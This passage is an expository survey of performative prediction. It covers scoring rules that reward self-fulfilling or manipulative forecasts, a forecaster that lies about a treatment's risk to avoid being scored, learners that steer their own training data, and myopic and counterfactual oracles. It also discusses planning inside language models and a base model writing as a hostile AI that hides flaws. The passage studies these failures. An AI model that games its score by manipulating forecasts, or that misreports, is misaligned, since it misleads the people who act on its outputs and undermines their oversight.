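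Sometimes no honest forecast exists, because every possible forecast leads to a different probability from the one it states. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecast of 90% is far too high because it leads to extra care, and a forecast of 20% is far too low because it leads to ordinary care. Gradient descent would keep moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster that chose the forecast with the best expected score would choose exactly 70%, so the patient would get no extra care. Its expected Brier loss would be (0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.09 = 0.13, while any forecast above 70% has an expected loss of more than 0.41. The forecast with the best score leads to the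 most deaths, even though the forecaster has no preference about whether patients die.

### Repairing the score

If the scoring rule causes the problem, a different one might fix it. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as we like to a fixed point, provided the world doesn't react too sharply to the forecast. But any such rule must penalize some errors exponentially more than others. It might pay a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one half. If there are several fixed points, either the highest or the lowest still scores best. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule guarantees small errors. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive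 to manipulate in one model of yes-or-no forecasts.

The hospital could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one for each treatment. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this restores a correct answer if the forecast influences the outcome only through the action people take. In the intensive care unit, the correct forecasts are 90% without extra care and 20% with it, whatever the hospital then does.

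The forecaster may still have a reason to lie. If it reports honestly, the hospital gives the extra care and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it says that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds the care and never tests that claim. The forecaster is then scored only on its forecast of 90% without extra care, which has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Boeken and colleagues proved more generally that ordinary proper scoring rules fail to reward correct performative forecasts even when correct ones exist.

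One of their solutions is to score only the gap between the forecast, p, and the probability it brings about, f(p). The expected Brier loss is the squared gap, (p − f(p))², plus the remaining uncertainty, f(p)(1 − f(p)). A forecaster can lower the second term by making the world more predictable, so this solution leaves that term out. We can't observe f(p) directly, but if the same forecast applies to two independent cases with outcomes y₁ and y₂ (each 1 or 0), the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals the squared gap on average. In the share example, all three fixed points now score 0, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the extremes. However, this method needs repeated cases under the same forecast, so it doesn't work for one-off events such as a particular war or election.

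Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and give each one its own score minus the other's. If both tell the lie about extra care, the hospital withholds the care, both have the same loss, and each gets 0. If one switches to the truth, and the hospital goes by the more hopeful forecast for each treatment, the patient gets the extra care. The liar's expected loss is then (0.95 − 0.2)² + 0.16 = 0.72 and the honest forecaster's is 0.16, so the honest forecaster gets 0.56. A forecaster gains nothing by pushing the hospital towards the more predictable treatment, because that helps both forecasters equally. Hudson proved that under these rules the hospital chooses the best treatment in every equilibrium. The proof assumes that every forecaster has the true probabilities and aims only to maximise its score. In a toy environment, training on this competitive score also removed manipulative behaviour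 that models had already learned.

### Incentives hidden from the learner

In these examples, the forecaster uses a model of how people react to choose its forecasts. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigated whether much simpler learners would come to influence their own future data. They call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learner would not learn to follow it, however long it trains. Their experiments show that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the measure of success stays the same.

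In the first experiment, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number is not random at the next step and is trivial to predict. Getting a better score later therefore requires adding at least 0.25 to the squared error now.

In the second, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, and receives these rewards:

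| Previous move | Reward if it defects now | Reward if it cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more immediate reward than cooperating. But a learner that always defects gets −0.5 every round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner to maximize only its present reward, so it ought to defect. They counted cooperation as a failure because it meant the learner was giving up immediate reward to change its future situation.

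With ordinary training, learners almost never failed either test. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. At intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the size of each training step. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests. No learner had to look ahead for this to happen, because those that happened to influence their data in a useful way scored better later and were copied.

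Copying can have this effect even if it happens after every round. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to be in the better row of the table. Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, can produce the same error without a population. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It mostly repeated its last move, so it mostly received −0.5 for repeated defection and 0 for repeated cooperation.

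To address this, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of a learner's sacrifice went to the learner that replaced it. This cut failures on both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, but cooperation still reached about 20% with ten learners and copying after every round.

It did not work well in a third experiment, on a simulated news service where showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw tended to leave. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate predictions of clicks. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. In most runs, nearly all the remaining users eventually belonged to one type. Some drift was built into the simulation, so the finding is that population-based training increased it, and only among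 learners with an accuracy above 60%.

The steering in these experiments comes from the training process. A learner in the first experiment that predicts 0.6 has no model of how its prediction affects the other number. If it were frozen and tested on its own, it would fail the agency test of Kenton and colleagues, because it would keep predicting 0.6 even if that effect disappeared. The learner and the copying procedure together would pass. The same kind of steering could arise if a company kept whichever of its forecasting models had performed best over the past year, even if it trained each one only to predict.

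### What past data cannot show

The obvious way to avoid this is to train a forecaster on historical questions, whose answers it can't affect, and then freeze it. This removes the incentive during training but doesn't determine what the forecaster will do once people act on its forecasts.

Three forecasters might follow these rules:

- Report the probability that the event would have if nobody saw the forecast.
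- Report a probability that will still be correct after people have seen it.
- Report whatever has the best expected score.

Suppose all three first answer a historical question on which the evidence supports 20%. They then forecast the run on the newspaper's bank, which would have a 20% chance if the newspaper printed nothing. (That last figure is invented.)

| Rule | Historical question | Forecast of a bank run | Chance of a run afterwards |
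|---|---|---|---|
| As if nobody saw it | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| Still correct afterwards | 20% | 10%, 60% or 90% | 10%, 60% or 90% |
| Best expected score | 20% | 100% | 95% |

The three rules give the same answer to every historical question, so they have the same loss and no historical data can distinguish them. AI safety researchers call a forecaster *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict, and *consequence-aware* if it takes them into account. Only the first rule is consequence-blind.

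The second rule accounts for the forecast's effects without preferring any of them, so the test of Kenton and colleagues must be applied carefully. An honest forecaster following this rule would change its answer if readers reacted differently, because the fixed points would move. To detect steering, we have to see how a forecaster chooses among several honest answers. Suppose that 30% and 80% are both fixed points. A forecaster that minimizes expected loss picks 80%, where the expected loss is 0.16 rather than 0.21. If the lower fixed point moves to 10%, where the expected loss is 0.09, it switches to 10%. A forecaster that always picks the higher fixed point gives 80% in both cases.

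There is an argument that training would favour honest reporting. All these forecasters estimate probabilities, but one that follows the third rule must also calculate which announcement would score best. That calculation never changes the answer during training, so a simpler network would omit it. Hudson lists several ways the third rule could arise anyway. A model may have learned to search among possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Companies may select among models by their performance in use, as in population-based training. Or a model trained only on historical data may generalise to the third rule once its forecasts can influence events. The argument from simplicity seems reasonable for a network that goes straight from evidence to a probability, but it is weaker for one that already weighs its own computations by how much they would improve its score, because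 that network has the machinery for the extra step.

Today's AI forecasters are in this position. Turtel and colleagues' forecasting model learned only from settled outcomes, so it could be accurate under any of the three rules. *FutureWorld* uses live questions for training, which is closer to the retraining loop, but its forecasts could affect the data only if enough people acted on them. Researchers could compare the rules directly by asking a trained forecaster about events in a simulated market where the researchers control how traders react.

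### Hidden answers, myopia and blindness

Stuart Armstrong proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, which is trained to follow the first rule. A random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone until the event is over, and engineers train the oracle only on those occasions. It learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and it continues to do so when people do see it.

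The method discards most of the data. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, then 1,000 training examples require about 100,000 questions. The method can also fail because people who want a hidden answer badly enough will ask again in different words. If they see the second answer, the first no longer describes a world without the oracle's influence.

Hiding one oracle's answer also doesn't help if there are others. Suppose two companies each have a counterfactual oracle for the share in the earlier example, and traders see both forecasts. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for the effect of the other's. If one predicts 0.55, the other predicts 0.57. The first then predicts 0.61, and the forecasts drift to 1 as before. Armstrong's oracle could instead predict a world without oracles, but nobody can create that world, even occasionally, to train the oracle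 on it. Its forecasts would also become less useful as people came to depend on oracles. A commenter on the 2012 taxonomy imagined governments and businesses that rely on predictors and keep getting the answer that the economy would crash without predictors.

Another proposal is to make the oracle *myopic*, so that it maximizes only its score on the present question. An oracle that maximizes its total score can gain by influencing what people ask next. It would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions if it were scored on the number of accurate answers, or from people no longer asking if it were scored on having few errors. It might give a worse answer today to bring this about. A myopic oracle has no such incentive, but it can still manipulate the event it is forecasting. The newspaper's AI would announce that a bank run was certain even if nobody ever asked it another question. Myopia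 is also hard to guarantee, as Krueger and colleagues' second experiment shows. They had set the learner to ignore future rewards, but it sometimes cooperated anyway.

Myopia may fail in a less obvious way if the oracle reasons about copies of itself. Suppose a hundred copies answer questions in sequence, and each can make the next copy's question easier by answering slightly less accurately. An oracle that considers only what its present answer causes gains nothing by doing this. But an oracle that takes its own choice as evidence of what the other copies choose may reason that if it does this, the previous copy probably did too, which made its own question easier. This resembles the mistake Q-learning made in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the oracle would make it through deliberate reasoning.

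Consequence-blindness would remove all these incentives, because a consequence-blind oracle doesn't consider how its answer affects the present question or any other. A counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it is consequence-blind. It could predict a world without its influence and still choose its words for their effect in the real one, much as a person asked whether Harry Potter could beat Superman may give the answer that will impress their friends. No known training method reliably produces consequence-blindness. One idea is to keep the oracle from learning that it exists, but it might infer this from general knowledge, such as the fact that machines can make predictions, and it is hard to remove particular facts from a network completely.

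Even a perfectly consequence-blind oracle affects the world whenever people act on its answers. In the bank example, publishing its forecast of 20% lowers the chance of a run to 16%. If the newspaper repeatedly retrains it on what happened and publishes the new forecast, the forecast drifts to 10%. If the first forecast were above 60%, the same procedure would take it to 90%.

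## A language model trained only to predict text

A *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text, learns much as a forecaster learns from historical questions with known answers. Developers collect an enormous amount of writing and divide it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative of the logarithmic score for the actual next token, so its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each token follows that text. In the sentence "The answer is a question", the model makes four predictions, starting with "answer" after "The" and "is" after "The answer".

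People wrote the training documents before training started, and the model's predictions don't change them. If the model gives "answer" a tiny probability after "The", its loss is high, but it still predicts the following word from the original text, "The answer". Researchers call this *teacher forcing*. Because the text is fixed, the model can't improve its score by making the text easier to predict.

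Suppose a story is equally likely to continue with "hare" or "rabbit". The loss on the rest of the story is 1 bit after "hare" and 3 bits after "rabbit" (invented numbers), where a bit is the loss from giving 50% probability to something that then happens. An accurate model gives each word 50%, but a model that skews its predictions toward the story that is easier to predict might give "hare" 90%.

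| Probability given to "hare" | Average loss on fixed text | Average loss if the model's own choice continues the story |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 bits | 3.00 bits |
| 90% | 3.74 bits | 1.67 bits |

In the last column, a program picks a word using the model's probabilities, continues the story from there and scores the model on the result. Exaggeration improves the model's score only in this setup, and base models train on fixed text instead.

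After training, people use the model to generate text. A program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, as many times as the user likes. The model's outputs now affect its later inputs, but it is no longer being trained.

### Laws and characters

In 2022 a pseudonymous researcher, janus, argued that AI safety writers had no good word for a language model trained only to predict text. The proposed word was *simulator*, with *simulacra* for the characters and processes that appear in the text. In this argument, "oracle" doesn't fit because training rewards realism rather than truth. After a question, a base model may predict a wrong answer, or a second question, if such a document would probably continue that way. Nor did janus think the model was an agent. On this account, the model is to its characters as the laws of physics are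 to the things that obey them. A character's failure at a task therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, just as a student's failure in an exam doesn't show a defect in the laws of physics.

Suppose a prompt describes a town council that will vote tonight on a dam. Ana wants the dam built, and Ben opposes it because it would flood his farm. Ruiz, the only undecided member, cares about jobs. If the prompt ends as Ana stands up to speak, a good model might have her promise that the dam will employ three hundred people. If it ends as Ben stands up, the model might have him point out that forty people work on the farms the dam would flood. The same parameters produce both speeches, and each speech serves its speaker's aim.

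janus calls the general principle the *prediction orthogonality thesis*. A model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. This follows if agents can combine any goal with any level of intelligence, and if agents are in principle predictable. Becoming a better predictor doesn't restrict a model to clever characters, because it also gets better at predicting fools and the weather.

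Training gives a base model no incentive to make text more predictable, improve itself or resist shutdown, because it never rewards a prediction for its consequences. An agent that valued good predictions should try to do all three, which is a reason to doubt that a single agent behind all the characters wants to predict text. According to janus, Branwen once said that anyone who uses such a model for long begins to think of it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus finds this as unnatural as calling physics an agent that cares only about running the universe correctly.

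Branwen has also argued that language models show an enormous amount of agency, because agents wrote all the text the models learned from. Machine learning researchers call learning to act by imitating records of how others acted *behavioural cloning*. Branwen points out that within weeks of getting access to OpenAI's model in June 2020, somebody connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it autonomous. The person Branwen was answering agreed that such models use tools when people supply them, but saw no drive to change the world in models that "react to stimuli, then go silent again."

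Both seem right about different things. A model that has learned to imitate Ana and Ben can argue as well as either of them, but that doesn't mean it favours one side of the vote. If it can't tell who will speak next, it divides its probability between their two speeches, whereas an agent that wanted the dam built would choose the most persuasive speech for it. And as janus notes, a lot of text, such as the year in a date, isn't a step in anyone's plan.

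A commenter on janus's argument raised the harder objection that prediction is the training task, but what kind of system the training produces is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar distinction, and adds that at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of sensations. The comparison with physics describes how text unfolds when a program runs the model repeatedly, but it doesn't establish what happens inside the network.

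### Testing the model and its characters

Kenton and colleagues' test gives different results for the model and its characters. To test Ana, we change what her words would achieve in the story. If Ruiz cares about fish instead of jobs, a good model has Ana promise a channel that lets trout swim past the dam, and has Ben warn that the trout won't use it. Within the story, both characters pass the test. Each keeps the same aim and changes their words because those words would now have different effects.

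We can test the model as we tested the rain forecaster, by changing what its output does in the real world. Suppose its operators double its memory whenever it produces the word "jobs". The frozen model has no information about this unless the text mentions it, so without a mention its probabilities stay the same. A mention will probably change them, but the direction depends on who is speaking. A character who wants more computing power would say "jobs", and one who is afraid of powerful machines would avoid the word. Researchers could look for a goal of the model's own by repeating the experiment with many characters who have opposing aims and checking whether the probabilities shift towards the same outcome for all of them.

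Unlike a thermostat together with its designers, a base model together with its gradient descent does not pass the test. Developers could change what the model's words will do after its release, and as long as they kept the same training text, every step of training would be the same. (The developers themselves are agents, of course, and might choose different text.)

The characters' agency can still affect the real world. If a user connects the program to an email account and Ruiz is a real person, Ana's arguments may win a real vote. This resembles the three-line loop that turns a predictor into an agent, except that here the goal is in the text, and the user may not have put it there. For example, a base model continuing a thriller may introduce a saboteur because thrillers often have them.

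### Harder than being human

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that learning from human writing doesn't limit a model to the writers' abilities. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its series of language models.) Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "8,633, 89, 97" only had to choose two primes and multiply them. The model sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. No one can do this when the primes are very large, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT to manage it, but a model that could factor more of the numbers would always have a lower loss.

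Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper records what an experiment found, so predicting it may require predicting the experiment's outcome. An author may have worked for days on a passage that the model has to predict token by token, with a fixed amount of computation for each. The model also has to predict the mistakes people make. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows a man well enough to reproduce his errors on stage but is less error-prone than he is.

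Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. Several commenters objected to the comparison. One argued that predicting text almost perfectly is harder than being a person, but so is playing perfect chess, and neither fact shows how far a particular system will get. Another complained that the title is about what GPTs are, while the argument is only about what they train on. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, that the task keeps rewarding improvement past the human level.

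That narrower claim seems correct, but it is about ability, not goals. A system can factor 8,633 without having any preference about the world outside the calculation. Still, if the skill of the characters a model portrays is limited only by the model's ability, and that ability can exceed that of the people who wrote the text, then a base model might one day portray a planner more capable than any person.

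Alignment researchers had earlier disagreed about whether predicting a planner requires planning. One considered a person who answers a complex mathematical question by breaking it into parts. To predict the answer, a machine would probably have to break the question up too, and if it chose unhelpful parts it would need a huge amount of computing power. It would therefore have to choose what to think about at least as well as the person does, though its choices might be different. The argument is stronger for someone who thinks for two weeks than for someone who thinks for a minute, because pattern recognition might be enough to predict the result of a minute's thought.

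The other side replied that a network needs no built-in planning faculty to predict planners, just as it needs no built-in weather faculty to predict weather. The two sides largely agreed, since both thought training could produce the ability to plan without anyone designing it. The remaining safety worry was that a predictor might become good at planning towards an objective but stay mediocre at working out which objective a person has. Asked to predict Ana's next move, it might wrongly conclude that she wants to ruin Ben's farm and output an excellent plan for doing so. A fully accurate predictor wouldn't make this mistake, so the danger comes from models that predict well but imperfectly.

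### A dangerous author

An accurate predictor with no goals of its own can still produce dangerous text if it predicts that the text's author is dangerous. Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed this argument in 2023. For example, someone who wants a brilliant research paper might give a base model the title and opening lines and let it write the rest. The model predicts how the document would continue, which depends on who probably wrote it. The more the opening suggests superhuman ability, the more likely it is that the author is an AI, which may have goals of its own.

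Suppose the model gives a 20% chance that an AI wrote a given paper and an 80% chance that a human did. One AI author in ten could produce either of the papers below, and a quarter of the AI authors want to mislead their readers. (These numbers are invented.)

| Paper requested | Human authors who could write it | Chance that the author is an AI | Chance that the author is a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
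| Good | 1 in 20 | 33% | 8% |
| Brilliant | 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 24% |

In the second row, about one sample in four is the model's best reconstruction of what a hostile AI would write, perhaps with a flaw hidden in a design that people will build. The predictor has no preference for this result, and its output matches the probabilities it assigns. The argument resembles the one about scheming beings inside Solomonoff induction, but it doesn't require anyone to simulate a universe. A partial remedy is to ask only for work that a human could plausibly have written, and to give the model good evidence that the author is human. That limits the risk, but it also gives up the superhuman help that made the model attractive.

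### Preparing for later tokens

These arguments don't examine the network's internal workings, but researchers have begun to look there for signs that models plan. A base model's predictions can't change its training text, but its calculations at one token can help it predict later tokens, because attention lets the network reuse its earlier internal activity. Training could therefore reward a model for working something out before it is needed.

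In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compare two explanations for why researchers find information about future words inside models. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something useless for the present token because it will help with later ones. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the present token, and this happens to be useful later as well. To test which explanation was right, they trained some models *myopically*, so that the loss at a later token never adjusted the calculations at earlier ones. Myopic training can still produce breadcrumbs, but it doesn't reward pre-caching.

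They first designed a numerical task that a small network can solve only by preparing values in advance. In one version, the ordinary network's loss was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero. So networks learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. The difference was much smaller on ordinary English, with a 124-million-parameter network using the GPT-2 architecture.

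| GPT-2 network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary network's prediction loss by 2.05, and the myopic network, which is trained without any incentive to prepare for later tokens, keeps 94% of that improvement. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models mostly leave "breadcrumbs", meaning that what they compute to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic networks grew with size.

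*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a larger gap in a different setting. Tiny networks trained on simple children's stories had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The myopic networks represented grammar about as well as the ordinary ones, so pre-caching seems to matter for something more complex. But in Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, the internal features that most influenced later predictions were not the ones that best revealed upcoming words. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that a model's apparent look-ahead comes mostly from breadcrumbs.

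Pre-caching is an internal decision, or at least a habit that functions like one. It supports the early steps of the argument that prediction leads to wanting, because training on fixed text does reward calculations for their later usefulness. But those calculations only improve the model's own later predictions. They don't bring it any closer to influencing what the next token will be, let alone anything outside the text.

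### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Rhyming verse gives a clearer case of planning, because a poet who wants to end a line on a certain word has to prepare for it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace its calculations, they built a simplified copy of the network from *features*, patterns of activity that each stand for a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

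Lindsey and colleagues then altered these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and used different words leading up to it. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. The change worked only when they made it at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku is also a commercial assistant with training beyond text prediction, so the result doesn't by itself show what prediction alone produces.

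Base models show some of the same behaviour. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base versions of nearly all of them. The researchers averaged a model's internal activity over 85 lines that rhyme with one sound, did the same for another sound, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line. This usually changed the rhyme at the end of the second line, and often the words before it too. One model continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

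Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a poem's second line prepared for the rhyme. They took second lines out of their poems, removed the last word and had each model fill it in again. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, although it could no longer see the first line.

Other researchers have found less planning with stricter tests. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words before it. They studied the Qwen-3 models, which also have training beyond prediction. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should produce "an", because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models always produced "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in over 80% of the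 cases that required it. Suppressing its "accountant" features made it produce "an" less often.

In couplets, however, the Qwen models mostly did not plan their rhymes ahead. Near the end of the second line, they copied the rhyming sound from the end of the first. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40% of the time, but the words before it set up the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

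Part of the disagreement arises because finding information about a goal inside a network doesn't show that the network acts on it, as with the map in the maze experiment. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, and these worked well on the largest models in three families. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, and they traced most of the effect to five attention components. The replacement had almost no effect in any other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, because those models still relied on the rhyming word itself.

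### Steering a line or guessing its author

Claude's "rabbit" features raise the probability of "like", which leads towards "rabbit". This looks like choosing a word for its effect. But a pure predictor would do the same thing if it were guessing what the poet had in mind. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that the poet is heading for "rabbit" and 40% for "habit". A poet heading for "rabbit" writes "like" at this point half the time, and one heading for "habit" does so 5% of the time. The probability of "like" is then

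0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32.

If researchers suppress "rabbit", leaving only "habit", the probability falls to 0.05. (The numbers are invented.) The intermediate words change just as they did in the experiments, although the predictor has only updated its estimate about the author.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change which words lead to a rhyme. They could show a base model a long series of couplets in which the second line rhymes with the first unless it contains "like". A model that only predicts should keep using "like" as often as the examples do and leave those lines unrhymed, while a model that steers towards rhymes should stop using the word. Even if the model stopped using it, the steering might belong to the poet the model is portraying, and a different prompt could produce a poet who avoids rhyme.

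Planning a line of verse is weak evidence that a model steers events in the world. The rhyme experiments show that some models represent a later word and choose earlier words to fit it. A dangerous planner would also need this skill, but here the planned outcome is only a word in the text, and it changes with every prompt.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be one reason the planning they found is so limited. If a model fails to predict "an" during training, the text supplies "an" anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. The model is penalized once for its mistake and never has to finish a sentence that it has started badly. They expect more pressure to plan in models that have to continue from their own earlier words, as in some kinds of reinforcement learning.

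## The brain as a prediction machine

Unlike a base model during training, a brain makes predictions that affect its later input. If you reach for a cup and miss, the miss changes what you see and feel next. According to a family of theories called *predictive processing*, the brain otherwise learns much as a base model does, by predicting its input and correcting its errors. Some supporters also hold that prediction accounts for everything people want. If they are right, at least one kind of predictor has goals, and we can ask how it acquired them.

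*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) explains that predictive theories describe the brain as a hierarchy. Higher areas predict the activity of lower areas, and lower areas send back the *prediction error*, the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The brain can reduce this error by revising the prediction to fit the world, which is perception, or by acting to make the world fit the prediction, which researchers call *active inference*. On this account, when you move your hand to a mug, your brain predicts the sensations of a hand that is already there, and reflexes move your arm until the prediction is true. Likewise, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry, and so expects to press the lever.

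Whether the brain revises or acts depends on *precision*, the weight it gives to a prediction or to the evidence against it. Suppose your brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C and your senses indicate 35°C. With equal weights, it would settle on 36°C. If the prediction has 99 times the weight, it settles on 36.98°C, and almost all of the error remains until you warm up. (The numbers are invented.)

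### A goal as a probability distribution

Levine (2026) sets out the mathematics in *Math for AI Safety*. The *surprise* of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability, which is also a forecaster's loss under the logarithmic score. Exact probabilities often take too much computation, so in this theory the brain minimises *variational free energy* instead of surprise. Free energy equals the surprise plus a penalty for the distance between the brain's belief and the correct one, so it is never less than the surprise.

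To get from perception to action, the theory adds a *goal distribution*, g, which gives high probabilities to the observations that the agent would like to receive. If Q(x) is the probability of observation x under some plan, the plan's expected surprise is

−Σ Q(x) ln g(x).

If we define utility as u(x) = ln g(x), the plan with the lowest expected surprise is also the plan with the highest expected utility. Conversely, any bounded utility over observations equals ln g plus a constant for some distribution g, so maximizing its expected value is the same as minimizing expected surprise under g.

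For example, a hungry person can stay in her room, where she will certainly remain hungry, or go out, which gives her an 80% chance of a meal. Her goal distribution gives 90% to being fed and 10% to being hungry, so being fed has a surprise of 0.105 and being hungry 2.303. Going out has an expected surprise of 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.54, and staying has 2.30, so she goes out. The table compares this with two other ways to measure surprise.

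| Probabilities used to measure surprise | Stay | Go out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: fed 90%, hungry 10% | 2.30 | 0.54 | Go out |
| Goal: fed 10%, hungry 90% (a hunger striker) | 0.11 | 1.86 | Stay |
| Her own forecast for each action | 0 | 0.50 | Stay |

In all three rows she makes the same predictions about what each action leads to. As with the agents that wanted a light on or off, her predictions don't determine her choice.

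Active inference also rewards plans for the information they are likely to bring. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a small maze that has cheese in one arm, an electric shock in the other, and a cue that shows which is which. The agent can't leave an arm once it enters, so it should visit the cue first. Their agent plans only one step ahead and can't foresee that the cue will help it get the cheese. It still visits the cue because the cue provides one bit of information. Levine describes this reward as a substitute for planning that takes less computation.

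With the information term, the full score becomes

Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/g(x)) + expected ambiguity,

where the ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would still be, on average, if the agent knew the true state of the world. The first part is zero only if the outcomes match the goal distribution exactly, which has an odd consequence. Suppose the hungry person can choose between a certain meal and a 90% chance of one, and whether she has eaten fully determines what she observes, so that the ambiguity is zero. The certain meal then scores 0.11 and the uncertain one scores 0. Lower is better, so she takes the uncertain meal. A utility maximiser would take the certain one. The oddity shrinks as the goal distribution approaches 100%. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* (2021) describes the difference as a tendency to keep one's options open, and reports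 an experiment in which it explained people's choices better than utility maximisation did.

### The dark room

The last row of the table is an example of the *dark room problem*, which Friston, Thornton and Clark discuss in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012). A brain that only tries to avoid surprise relative to its own forecasts should find a dark, silent room and stay there, but people find such rooms unbearable after a while. Hunger doesn't resolve the problem, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, as Sun and Firestone point out in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there and correctly forecasting that "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

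Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, reply that a brain that minimises its errors over the long term will be curious and leave the room to learn. This probably explains some exploration. But Sun and Firestone answer in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) that people also reread poems they know well, and that terminally ill people take trips they have always dreamed of, when they have little time left to benefit from better predictions.

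The standard reply is that surprise depends on the model making the predictions. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), natural selection has given animals prior beliefs that make low blood sugar and dehydration surprising. A person in a dark room is therefore in a state that her brain gives a low probability, even if she could easily have forecast it. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) notes that a bat might be comfortable there. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark add in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and peers.

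This reply uses the first row of the table, instead of the third, to explain why the person leaves the room. Sun and Firestone object that it reintroduces desires without acknowledging it. They imagine a room with an intravenous drip and a thermostat that keep every bodily variable at its expected level, and doubt that anyone would stay there either. A defender could add predictions about seeing friends and going on hikes, but an ascetic would need different predictions, and the only way to choose the right ones for each person is to find out what that person wants. Sun and Firestone compare this to behaviourism, which held that rewards explain all behaviour. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without any reward, B. F. Skinner answered that they find it rewarding, an explanation that would fit any behaviour at all.

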